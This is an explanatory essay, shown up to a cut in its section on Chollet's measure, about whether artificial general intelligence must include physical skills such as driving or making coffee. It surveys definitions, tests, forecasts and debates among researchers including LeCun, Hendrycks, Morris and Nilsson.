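# Does general intelligence require physical competence? Driving, embodiment and the definition of AGI

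## What is the dispute about?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI whose abilities are broad in the way human abilities are. People have never agreed on how broad those abilities must be or which ones count, and one long-running disagreement is about whether they must include physical skills. Language models, which developers train mainly to predict text and then to solve tasks, do very well at mathematics, writing and programming. Some researchers think this already makes them general, or nearly so. Others think an AI that cannot learn to drive, or to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, should not be called AGI, and a few think the term was a mistake from the start.

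A short exchange on the social network X on 4 July 2026 set out both views. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, wrote that current systems already beat most people on most problems that a person could solve on paper. Yann LeCun (2026), who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, disagreed, concluding that "the G in AGI is nonsense." He wrote that there were still no level-5 self-driving cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could, and certainly none that could learn to drive in a few hours of practice, as any teenager can. He added that no domestic robot could do the tasks a ten-year-old can do the first time someone asks, and that no robot was nearly as smart as a house cat.

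Wilson and LeCun could both be right about every fact they mentioned. They disagree about how much those facts matter. LeCun's reply also combines several separate complaints. A level-5 car is a product that engineers might build through decades of effort and enormous quantities of driving data, while a car that learned to drive in an afternoon would be a different kind of achievement. The closing line is about vocabulary. If "general" is nonsense, the word couldn't apply to any car, however fast it learned, so the absence of such cars can't be the reason for rejecting the word. LeCun has a separate argument for rejecting it, which is discussed below.

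The comparison with a young driver predates July. Gairola (2026), in *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*, reported that LeCun made it at a summit in India in February, using the example of a 17-year-old with 20 hours of practice. The number of hours varies between tellings, but the point is the same. In April, LeCun told a lecture audience that systems which manipulate language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

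### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" was in a military context. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud (1997) warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race that no country would know how to stop. The systems he described could replace human brains in anything from running a mine to piloting an aeroplane, and they did not have to be conscious. His examples therefore included at least one physical task from the beginning, though only as one among several.

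The people who later made the term popular had not read Gubrud. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title would cause controversy, so he emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insulting name for a chess program as good as Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" in John Searle's sense, which concerns whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

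The new term did have a good opposite in "narrow AI", a system that does one kind of thing. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* uses the book's definition, under which an AGI could solve problems without being restricted to one domain, "in the same sense that a human can". IBM's examples of narrow systems include chess programs, medical diagnosis and the software in self-driving cars. LeCun treats driving as something that exposes a lack of generality, while IBM treats it as a speciality. These views are compatible because driving well is different from learning to drive quickly, and a machine built for the road can drive well without any generality. *Essentials of general intelligence*, an early text of the field, relies on the same distinction when it describes general ability as what lets an entity acquire new specialised abilities.

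For some years, the people who used the term AGI were a small group with a poor reputation. In the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel says that a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 persuaded him that many AI researchers had similar ambitions but kept quiet for fear of what colleagues would think. Annual conferences followed from 2008. Goertzel insisted that they take no side on how to build an AGI, so researchers in both formal logic and robotics could take part. The founders therefore never had to settle whether a general intelligence needs a body.

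### How the meaning drifted

Business leaders then took over the term. Musser argues in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026) that its meaning has shifted so much that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Part of the trouble is that people have confused how broad an intelligence is with how capable it is. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, an AI well beyond the human level, or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Agüera y Arcas considers even the first large language models general, though they were barely articulate, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another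 early AGI researcher, doesn't think their successors qualify, because a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than a person does, rather than the whole internet.

Bach and Agüera y Arcas disagree about whether to judge a machine's general intelligence by the range of tasks it can do or by the resources it needs to learn them. They do not disagree about what current machines can do.

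Marketing has added to the confusion over what AGI means. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). At the press briefing the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. That may be too harsh on the researchers who still mean something by it, but a term too loose to support a contract will not settle whether a general intelligence must be able to make coffee. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI'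 as the north-star goal of AI research*, list an "illusion of consensus" among the traps that talk of AGI creates for the field. The July exchange is a fair example, since the two experts used the same term without a shared account of what would satisfy it.

Intelligence here means what a system can work out, learn and do, whereas consciousness is whether there is anything it is like to be that system. The dispute about driving and kitchen tasks concerns only intelligence, so someone could take either side while believing that no machine feels anything.

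### Is "general" nonsense?

LeCun's argument against the term "AGI" does not depend on robots. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said that people use "AGI" to mean human-level AI and assume without noticing that human intelligence is general. He considers it very specialised, a set of abilities that evolved because they were useful to one species. His proof is that a $30 gadget can beat its owner at chess. He also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorems, mathematical results showing that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. A method that does better on some problems must therefore do worse on others. LeCun concluded that nothing can be completely general.

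Goertzel had already conceded this point, so it does less damage to the AGI tradition than it might seem to. In his account of how the term arose, Goertzel called "general" problematic because every real system will be better at some problems than at others, but added that some systems can still be more general than others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes as far as LeCun, saying in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural".

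In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, responded to LeCun by accusing him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise somewhat, but argued that a brain is general in the sense that its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. On chess, he found it remarkable that creatures who evolved to hunt and gather had invented the game at all.

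LeCun is right that nothing is general over every conceivable problem, but hardly anyone who uses the word means that, just as nobody expects a general hospital to treat animals. Hassabis's reply is too broad, because a cheap laptop with enough memory could also run any computable procedure in theory, and nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason. The difficulty lies in his condition of "enough time, memory and data". Between these extremes, generality is a matter of degree. It depends on how wide a range of tasks a system can learn to do and how much experience it needs for each one. LeCun's example of the teenager is a complaint about how much experience is needed. The Decoder has also reported LeCun's view that intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, a standard that doesn't mention physical skill or driving.

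Despite their argument over the word, the two agreed on much about existing AI systems, at least at the start of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that neither considered large language models a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis thought the systems of the day were "nowhere near" AGI.

### Bodies, tasks and tests

Arguments about physical skill easily go wrong when the terms are vague. *Embodiment* means having sensors and actuators, such as motors or muscles, that let a system act on the physical world and sense the results. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair leg and turns away has a simple body in this sense, but a chess program on a laptop does not.

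A *physical task* is one that requires sensing and moving matter in real time, such as making coffee. Explaining how to make coffee is not a physical task. Chess is not one either, even though players move pieces, because two people can play it by post.

An *interface* is the set of inputs and outputs a mind uses to do a task, such as hands, an elephant's trunk, a keyboard or the controls of a car. Someone who writes a shopping list with a pen one week and dictates it to a phone the next is using the same mind through a different interface.

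*Competence* is what a system can do in principle, and *performance* is what it does in a given test with a given interface. Performance can understate competence, as when a good typist wears mittens, or overstate it, as when a pupil has seen the answer sheet. Both errors matter when testing a machine. LeCun's house cat, for example, has whiskers, soft paws and a very flexible spine. If a robot with stiff grippers and two cameras falls short of the cat, the cause may be worse software, a worse body or both, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

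### Three questions

People who argue about cars and kitchens are often answering different questions, and three of them need to stay apart.

The *definitional question* is whether physical competence is part of what "AGI" means. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, lists this among the points that remain "actively disputed". No experiment will settle it, because it is a choice about how to use a word, and a sensible choice depends on the word's purpose. Someone who wants to know when machines could take over all human work has good reason to count physical skills such as plumbing, but there is much less reason to count them if the question is when machines could take over mathematical research.

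The *evidential question* is whether success or failure at physical tasks is good evidence of how general a system is. A driving test could be informative even if driving is not part of the definition, just as a pulse tells a doctor something about a patient's health without being what health means. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, presents an argument that no single test of general intelligence is definitive but that evidence accumulates, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have already provided. If that is right, failing a driving test would be some evidence against a system's general intelligence, but not conclusive evidence.

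The *developmental question* is a causal one, about whether a mind must have, or have had, a body to become generally intelligent. LeCun's best-known argument here is that small children learn more about their surroundings just by watching than even the largest language model can learn from reading everything on the internet. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported this argument from a Paris conference in July. Watching doesn't require hands, but LeCun also likes to describe eight-month-olds in highchairs who use theirs to throw toys on the floor, one after another, to see whether everything falls. Even LeCun's own account therefore leaves open how much of the body contributes to learning.

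The same person can consistently give different answers to the definitional, evidential and developmental questions. Imagine a mathematician who loses all movement below the neck in an accident at forty but goes on proving theorems by dictating them to a computer. She can no longer make a cup of coffee or drive an ordinary car. A colleague might answer no to the definitional question, because she still has general intelligence and so physical skill cannot be part of what the term means. On the evidential question, the colleague might say that physical failure is often evidence about a person's mind. If a healthy adult still could not find their way around a kitchen after weeks of practice, one would wonder about that person's mind, but a spinal cord injury explains the mathematician's failure, so it is not evidence about hers. On the developmental question, the colleague might say that a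 mind does need a body, because the mathematician had forty years of reaching, walking and dropping things before the accident, and perhaps nobody gets as far as mathematics without some of that experience.

Another colleague could insist that general intelligence includes physical competence and still count her as generally intelligent. This colleague would say that she still knows how to make coffee and that the accident took away only her means of doing it. That rescues the definition, but it also lets a machine's defender say the same of a language model that has never had a robot to control. Someone then has to show that the model really has the competence.

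Wilson's remark about paper problems is a claim to generality only if one has already answered the definitional question in a certain way. LeCun's examples of cars and cats bear on the evidential question, as signs that something large is missing from current AI. He sets aside the definitional question and prefers to speak of "advanced machine intelligence", the kind found in animals as well as people. His research addresses the developmental question. His company, AMI Labs, has raised about a billion dollars to build "world models", systems that take the current state of the world and an imagined action and predict what would happen next. He expects them to learn from video, audio and other sensor data as well as text. He is betting that words alone are not enough, but not yet that the learner needs a body of its own.

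## Which definitions of AGI include physical tasks, and what difference does it make?

Most recent attempts to define AGI precisely leave out physical tasks, while older proposals and those concerned with jobs tend to include them. The choice can determine whether a particular machine counts as an AGI, and some physical requirements would also exclude people whom everyone regards as intelligent.

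### Definitions limited to cognitive tasks

"Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI. One came from Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who described an AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The paper, which Legg co-wrote, kept the restriction to cognitive tasks, meaning non-physical ones.

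"Levels of AGI" rates a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can manage. To reach the level "Competent AGI", a system must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Skilled adults are those who have the ability being tested, so a machine's English prose would be compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. In 2023 the paper placed ChatGPT and its rivals one level lower, at "Emerging AGI".

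"Levels of AGI" gives a fairly weak case for leaving out physical tasks. It notes that most existing definitions leave them out, which is an appeal to custom, and that robots seem to lag behind other AI systems. That lag is no reason to exclude physical tasks, since dropping whatever machines do worst makes a definition easier to meet without any machine improving. The paper also allows that a system might need a body to acquire some of its knowledge of the world, but it treats this as a question about how the system develops, not as part of the definition.

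Morris and colleagues conclude that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't a prerequisite for AGI. Their rating scale doesn't reflect that added generality, because its category for general systems covers only "non-physical tasks". A machine that could reason and cook would get the same rating as one that could only reason. They do treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite, so their definition covers the learning part of LeCun's complaint about the teenager who learns to drive in a few hours, but not the driving itself.

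*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive abilities, and turns this into a score from 0 to 100%. It leaves out motor skill and touch for a better reason: to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

Excluding physical abilities from a definition of AGI works well for grip strength or fingertip sensitivity, but less well for skill. After 20 hours of driving lessons, a learner has the same arms and eyes but a changed brain. If the aim is to measure minds, the ability to learn and control movements seems to belong in the definition, and only physical attributes such as strength should be left out.

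Hendrycks and colleagues also don't apply the principle to the senses in the same way. Vision and hearing each make up a tenth of their score, and the hearing section includes the quality of a system's voice and whether it can keep a musical beat. A well-educated adult who was completely blind would lose marks even if their mind was unimpaired.

### The list of human abilities behind the score

Hendrycks and colleagues took their categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Researchers in this tradition give many different tests to large numbers of people and look for scores that rise and fall together. People who do well on one kind of number puzzle, for instance, tend to do well on similar ones, which suggests a shared ability. The researchers arrange these abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing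 below it, and narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all major intelligence tests given to one person at a time are now based on this theory, openly or not.

The AGI score covers ten broad categories, each worth ten points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

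Longer versions of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list also include psychomotor abilities, such as manual dexterity, coordination and balance, and kinesthetic abilities, meaning the ability to sense the position and movement of one's own limbs. They list touch and smell too. Ordinary intelligence tests rarely cover any of these, so psychologists know less about how they relate to other abilities. None of them is among the AGI score's ten categories.

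A little movement remains under "speed". Two of its ten items are reaction times, one for a signal the test-taker expects and one for choosing between several possible signals. Another is the speed and accuracy of moving a pointer, "such as a virtual mouse". A person has to move something, usually a finger, to do any of these, but a computer program doesn't, so the remaining movement items are ones a machine can attempt without a body. If the justification is that each candidate should take the test through whatever interface it has, then a robot arm is also an interface, and the only reason to count the pointer and ignore the arm is convenience.

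### What happens if motor skills count?

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57%. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine points out of ten for general knowledge, and seven for reasoning. It got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Its predecessor GPT-4 had scored 27%.

Suppose someone added three motor domains with the same weight as the others, and anything without a working body scored zero on them. GPT-5 would score 57 out of 130, or about 44%. An adult who was paralysed from the neck down and perfect on the original ten domains would score 100 out of 130, or about 77%. The table also includes a version with a single motor domain, and an imaginary machine that moves perfectly but can do nothing else.

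| Illustrative case | Original ten domains | One motor domain added | Three motor domains added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 25% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 52% | 44% |
| Paralysed adult, perfect on the ten | 100% | 91% | 77% |
| Imaginary machine that can only move | 0% | 9% | 23% |

Adding the extra domains tells us nothing new about GPT-5. Every candidate without a body loses the same proportion of its score, so their order stays the same, and a reader who saw only the figure of 44% couldn't tell how much of the shortfall was due to poor memory and how much to having no body. The size of the loss also depends on whether motor skill counts as one ability or three, which is largely a choice about how finely to divide it. If it counts as three, the machine that can only move scores higher than GPT-4, which could write essays and programs.

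The greater difficulty is that a paralysed adult with perfect reasoning and memory would fall well short of general intelligence on the expanded test, because Hendrycks and colleagues treat 100% as the mark of AGI. Lowering the pass mark to 77% would let this person pass. But a robot with perfect motor skills would also pass even if it scored zero for reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, which nobody proposing a physical requirement wants.

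A supporter of motor items could avoid penalizing candidates that lack a suitable body by testing motor competence only in those that have one, or by giving everyone a substitute interface. Both options are reasonable, but they require competence instead of movement, and competence is much harder to test.

GPT-5 falls short of AGI whether or not the definition includes physical tasks. It missed the mark by 43 points on a test with almost no physical content, and its worst result was in memory. A physical requirement only starts to matter when a system is close to meeting the cognitive ones.

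### Google DeepMind's second list

Several of the same people, including Legg and Meredith Ringel Morris, later worked on *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) at Google DeepMind. The paper proposes ten cognitive faculties. One of them, "generation", is the ability to produce outputs, including speech, text and motor movements. The appendix lists motor control, the ability to control "a body or robotic actuators", alongside operating a computer and using tools.

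This goes further than the 2023 paper. Burnell and colleagues write that we should expect a generally intelligent system to have the abilities on their list, although they think some aspects of human cognition may not matter for machines. They add that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties can't match the generality of human intelligence.

Whether that excludes a language model without a robot depends on how the evaluator combines task scores. They want to compare each system, faculty by faculty, with a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school, but they give no fixed rule for combining different tasks into one faculty score. If an evaluator averaged the scores, a model that wrote and spoke very well might beat the median person at "generation" without moving anything. If an evaluator required a decent score on every ability, the same model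 would fail.

Burnell and colleagues also separate carrying out an action from deciding which action to take. Working out how to make coffee in a strange kitchen would fall under reasoning and planning, whereas pouring it would fall under generation. This distinction is useful for the whole dispute because a robot can fail at a physical task through either poor movement or poor reasoning. They say that touch, smell and a sense of temperature could be very useful for cooking, but they leave these out of their detailed list because nobody knows how much they matter for intelligence. As a result, they include the use of hands but mostly leave out the sense of touch that people rely on to use them.

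They would evaluate a whole system, including any built-in tools, so a model connected to a robot would be judged separately from the same model on its own. They acknowledge that this has an odd consequence, like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

### Coffee and the employment test

The best-known physical test comes from a 2007 interview with *PC World*, in which Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, doubted that a robot would ever make coffee in a house it had never entered. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) turned this into a detailed procedure. The robot starts outside the door of an ordinary home and has to knock or ring, explain itself and come in when invited. It must find the kitchen and the equipment, make coffee the way the householder likes it, and serve it in another room.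 It can ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

Adams and colleagues chose this test because the robot has to discover the problems as well as solve them. Even if it had a database of every coffee machine ever made, nobody could program its movements in advance for every combination of machine, cupboard and worktop. A ten-year-old who had practised for a week in different homes would pass in most houses. The researchers thought the only economical way to match that was to build a robot that could learn almost any household chore.

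That makes it a good test of adaptability as well as movement. The roadmap presents it as an equivalent of the Turing test for AGI with a body, not as a definition of AGI. The roadmap also includes a milestone in which an AI joins a high-school class through a simplified virtual world, where hidden helpers may see and hear for it. The AI doesn't need to balance, avoid obstacles or process video, but it has to make academic progress and get on with its classmates.

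*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the version of the coffee test that most people now encounter, suggesting that if a robot could pass, perhaps we should consider it generally intelligent. This makes passing sufficient, or nearly so, but leaves open whether a system that can't attempt the test could be generally intelligent. Even treating a pass as sufficient is risky. MIRI recalls that in 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring machines very close to superhuman intelligence, but the programs that reached that strength could only play chess. Making coffee is a much better test because kitchens vary much more than chessboards, but people have a poor record of guessing which tasks require general intelligence.

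Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, included cooking among five tests for AGI in 2022. Morris and colleagues list them as understanding a film, understanding a novel, working as a competent cook in any kitchen, writing a long program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Only the cooking test requires a robot. Marcus is also one of the 33 people who signed the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which doesn't include cooking. He could hold both positions if he thinks cooking is good evidence of general intelligence but not part of its definition.

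In a 2005 article, quoted at length in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. He would measure progress by the fraction of these jobs they could do acceptably. His lecture slides present both tests as ways to tell whether a computer is intelligent.

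Nilsson's article gives a sample of 22 jobs. On a rough count, eight are plainly manual, including roofer's helper, dishwasher, farm worker and small engine repairer. Another four, such as security guard and shop assistant, mix physical work with talking and watching. The rest are jobs like paralegal, proofreader and programmer. A perfect AI without a body would therefore score between 45% and 64%, depending on how many of the mixed jobs it was credited with. Adams and colleagues describe the coffee test as a special case of Nilsson's test, and his list does include "maid and housekeeping cleaner".

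Nilsson expected colleagues to object that his test was far too difficult, and answered, "After all, humans do all of those things." Humans collectively do all 22 jobs, but no one person does, and few people could be both a good roofer's helper and a good marriage counsellor. MIRI imagined giving machines a vocational exam for each important job, including both the written and the driving exam for a commercial licence, and admitted that this was a bit unfair because probably no individual could pass them all. MIRI still preferred Nilsson's test because an AGI should be able to train itself much faster than a person. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject this approach, saying that they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI".

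People seem to disagree about physical tasks in large part because they measure AGI against different standards. If the standard is an individual mind, an AGI wouldn't need to lay bricks or drive, since many clearly intelligent people can't. But it would be absurd to leave out bricklaying if the standard is everything that people collectively do for a living.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, doesn't try to define AGI, so it doesn't have to choose whether to include physical tasks. Its AI capability indicators rate manipulation and robotic intelligence on their own scales, alongside language, problem solving and others, so a government can see that a system is strong in one and weak in another without combining them into a total. The indicators build on earlier OECD work. In the studies behind the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, experts rated how well AI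 and robotics would do on tasks from real occupations. In their ratings, AI did well on basic language and reasoning, but intricate manual work remained hard. For most practical purposes, separate scales are more informative than a single verdict, though they don't settle whether to call a system AGI.

### How much paid work is physical?

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work", and doesn't mention bodies. Morris and colleagues argued in a footnote that OpenAI probably didn't have robots in mind, because it had closed its robotics division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since a company can stop working on robots because progress is slow, without deciding that physical work such as plumbing isn't valuable.

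Under this wording, the answer depends on how much work is physical. A useful starting point is a 2020 estimate by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, who were studying the pandemic rather than AI. They calculated that people could do 37% of jobs in the United States entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. The share of jobs was lower in poorer countries.

An AI that outperformed people at every one of these jobs and at nothing else would fall short of "most", whether one counted jobs or wages. But the other 63% of jobs in Dingel and Neiman's figures include some work that isn't physical: nurses write notes and plan care, and restaurant managers order stock and arrange shifts. To reach half, the AI would need another four percentage points if measured by wages, which is about 7% of the value of on-site work, or another 13 points if measured by jobs, which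 is about a fifth of on-site work. Neither looks impossible for a system without a body. The most natural reading of "economically valuable" weights work by what people pay for it, so such a system could probably meet OpenAI's definition, though only narrowly.

An AI could also stop meeting the definition without losing any ability. If AI made office work very cheap, people might spend a larger share of their money on things that still required manual work, and the same AI could then do less than half of all valuable work. That is awkward for a definition of intelligence, though sensible for a measure of economic importance.

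Morris and colleagues also object that economic definitions can confuse what a system could do with what it has been put to work doing. Nilsson avoided this problem by requiring only the capability to automate a job. The distinction matters especially for physical jobs, because robots take time to manufacture. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts production in 2025 at roughly 16,000 humanoid robots, doubling every six months. If someone wrote software tomorrow that could do every manual job, it would meet Nilsson's standard at once, but people would still do nearly all of that work for years.

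### Two forecasts, one with a robot

Forecasters have had to take a position on these questions because they need criteria that someone can check. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asks when a single system will meet a list of requirements. A copy on the prediction market Manifold uses the same list. Its requirements include passing for human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose the machine, and assembling a complicated model car "when equipped with appropriate actuators". A companion question about "weakly general" AI has easier requirements, such as exam questions and a video game, and doesn't require a robot.

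The phrase about actuators is well drafted because it requires physical competence without requiring the AI to come with a body. A model that has never had hands isn't disqualified in advance, since someone can supply them and test it.

In a July 2026 copy of the Metaculus page, the median forecast is 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the version with the model car, a gap of a little over three years. In October 2025, the medians shown on the page for Barnett's question were August 2027 and October 2033, a gap of about six years. The gap shrank almost entirely because the forecast for the model-car version moved about three years earlier.

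The robot requirement may not explain the whole gap, because the harder question also has a harder conversation test. The medians don't show which requirement accounts for the later date. The forecasts also haven't been very steady. In 2023, The Decoder reported that the community then expected weakly general AI in January 2026. Still, people who accept both questions as reasonable versions of "general AI" expect them to be resolved years apart.

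### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

In September 2026, days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Nvidia supplied the chips on which OpenAI trained the model, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. OpenAI's Greg Brockman went further than he had at the launch, saying in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

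The AGI Society, which organises the field's annual conference, answered within days. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed, including the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars.

Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, which is directly relevant to the ability to learn new tasks that Morris and colleagues require. But all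 of these tests take place on a computer, and the AGI Society notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

| Definition or test | Does physical skill count? | What would settle the matter for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | No | Comparisons with skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Barely | Full marks in all ten domains, including long-term memory storage |
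| Burnell and colleagues | Yes, within one faculty of ten | Human comparisons in every faculty, and a rule for combining the tasks |
| Coffee test | Yes | A robot to control and a stranger's kitchen |
| Employment test | Yes, in proportion to manual jobs | Trials of the jobs themselves, manual ones included |
| OpenAI's charter | Depends on how one measures work | Comparisons with workers across most of the economy |

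The case for calling Astra AGI is strongest under the definition by Morris and colleagues, and giving it a robot to control would not change that case. The case is weaker under OpenAI's own charter. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, the education writer Bauschard (2026) settled on "proto-AGI", partly because the public evidence didn't show that Astra was better than people at most economically valuable work. That evidence was missing for office work too, so the objection would stand even if manual jobs were excluded.

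In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) had already done a similar exercise with the AI systems of 2024 and 2025. He took the claim that they were AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. The claim could not be judged under the economic family without data on whether AI was replacing workers. He did the scoring alone, and newer systems would do better, but the exercise shows that whether a system counted as AGI already depended on the definition, even without considering robots.

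The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with everything that several systems have done between them. Around the time of these claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model wrote the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and check it. By the same reasoning, the fact that Waymo's cars can drive does not mean that Astra can. Connecting the two and calling the result a single system would produce something like what MIRI in 2013 called "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best specialised programs. It would be excellent at a few things but could not learn a job that none of its parts could already do.

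## Should "general" mean the ability to learn new tasks?

A bundle of specialised programs may have many skills, but it cannot learn new ones. Many researchers conclude that "general" should describe how well a system learns new tasks, and that the tasks it can already do matter much less. LeCun makes a similar complaint in his remark about the teenager who learns to drive.

### The case against lists of skills

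Engineers can prepare a system for any list of tasks by programming in the solution to each one or training the system on enough examples, and a longer list only means more of the same work. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that unlimited prior knowledge or training data lets developers give a system as much skill as they want. He imagined a lookup table that stores a good action for each situation in its training data and, in a new situation, uses the action for the most similar stored situation. Because a video game can generate as many situations as anyone needs, a big enough table could play any video game well while hardly generalising at all.

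He thought the AI of the time had much the same weakness. OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

Skill is much better evidence of general ability in a person than in a machine. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that would also have worked for many other tasks. The same inference fails for a machine that got its skill in some other way. Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn many new tasks. This applies to driving and making coffee as much as to chess.

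Unlike a lookup table, people can master things that nothing prepared them for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, compares people with bees and beavers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a far bigger dam, strengthened inside with a honeycomb. People have no evolved instinct for building skyscrapers or spacecraft, and the first people to build them had no teacher who had done it before.

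The comparison credits individuals with some of what societies achieve. No one person could invent metallurgy, geometry and the crane and then build a skyscraper, and Chollet notes that people who pool their efforts over time can solve more kinds of problem than any of them could alone. But living together doesn't fully explain the difference, since beavers have done so for millions of years without moving beyond dams.

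Yudkowsky also separates general intelligence from human-level performance. People evolved special adaptations for walking, throwing stones and outwitting one another, alongside whatever makes them general. He thinks a mind might be general without all those adaptations. It could be weaker than a person overall and still learn a huge variety of things, and it wouldn't much resemble a person with a disability. On this view, a machine that couldn't walk or throw could still be general.

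*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sums up the argument with this advice: "don't ask how much something knows. Ask how much it learns." It treats generality as a matter of degree. Deep Blue could play only chess. A variant of the method behind the Go program AlphaGo broke records in chess, and the same method did very well at Atari games, but it couldn't have gone out to buy milk. Although the supplement acknowledges that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, Chollet has written down a formula for it.

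### Chollet's measure

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over some range of tasks. The measure allows for what the system knew at the start (its "priors"), how much it experienced while learning, and how far the task went beyond that experience (its "generalization difficulty"). Simplified, the score on a single task is:

v × S × G ÷ (P + E)

- S is the level of skill the system reaches.
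- v is how much we value that skill.
- G is generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that neither the system's starting knowledge nor its practice supplies directly. It runs from 0 to 1.
- P is the share of the solution that the system had before it began.
- E is the amount of relevant new information it received while learning.

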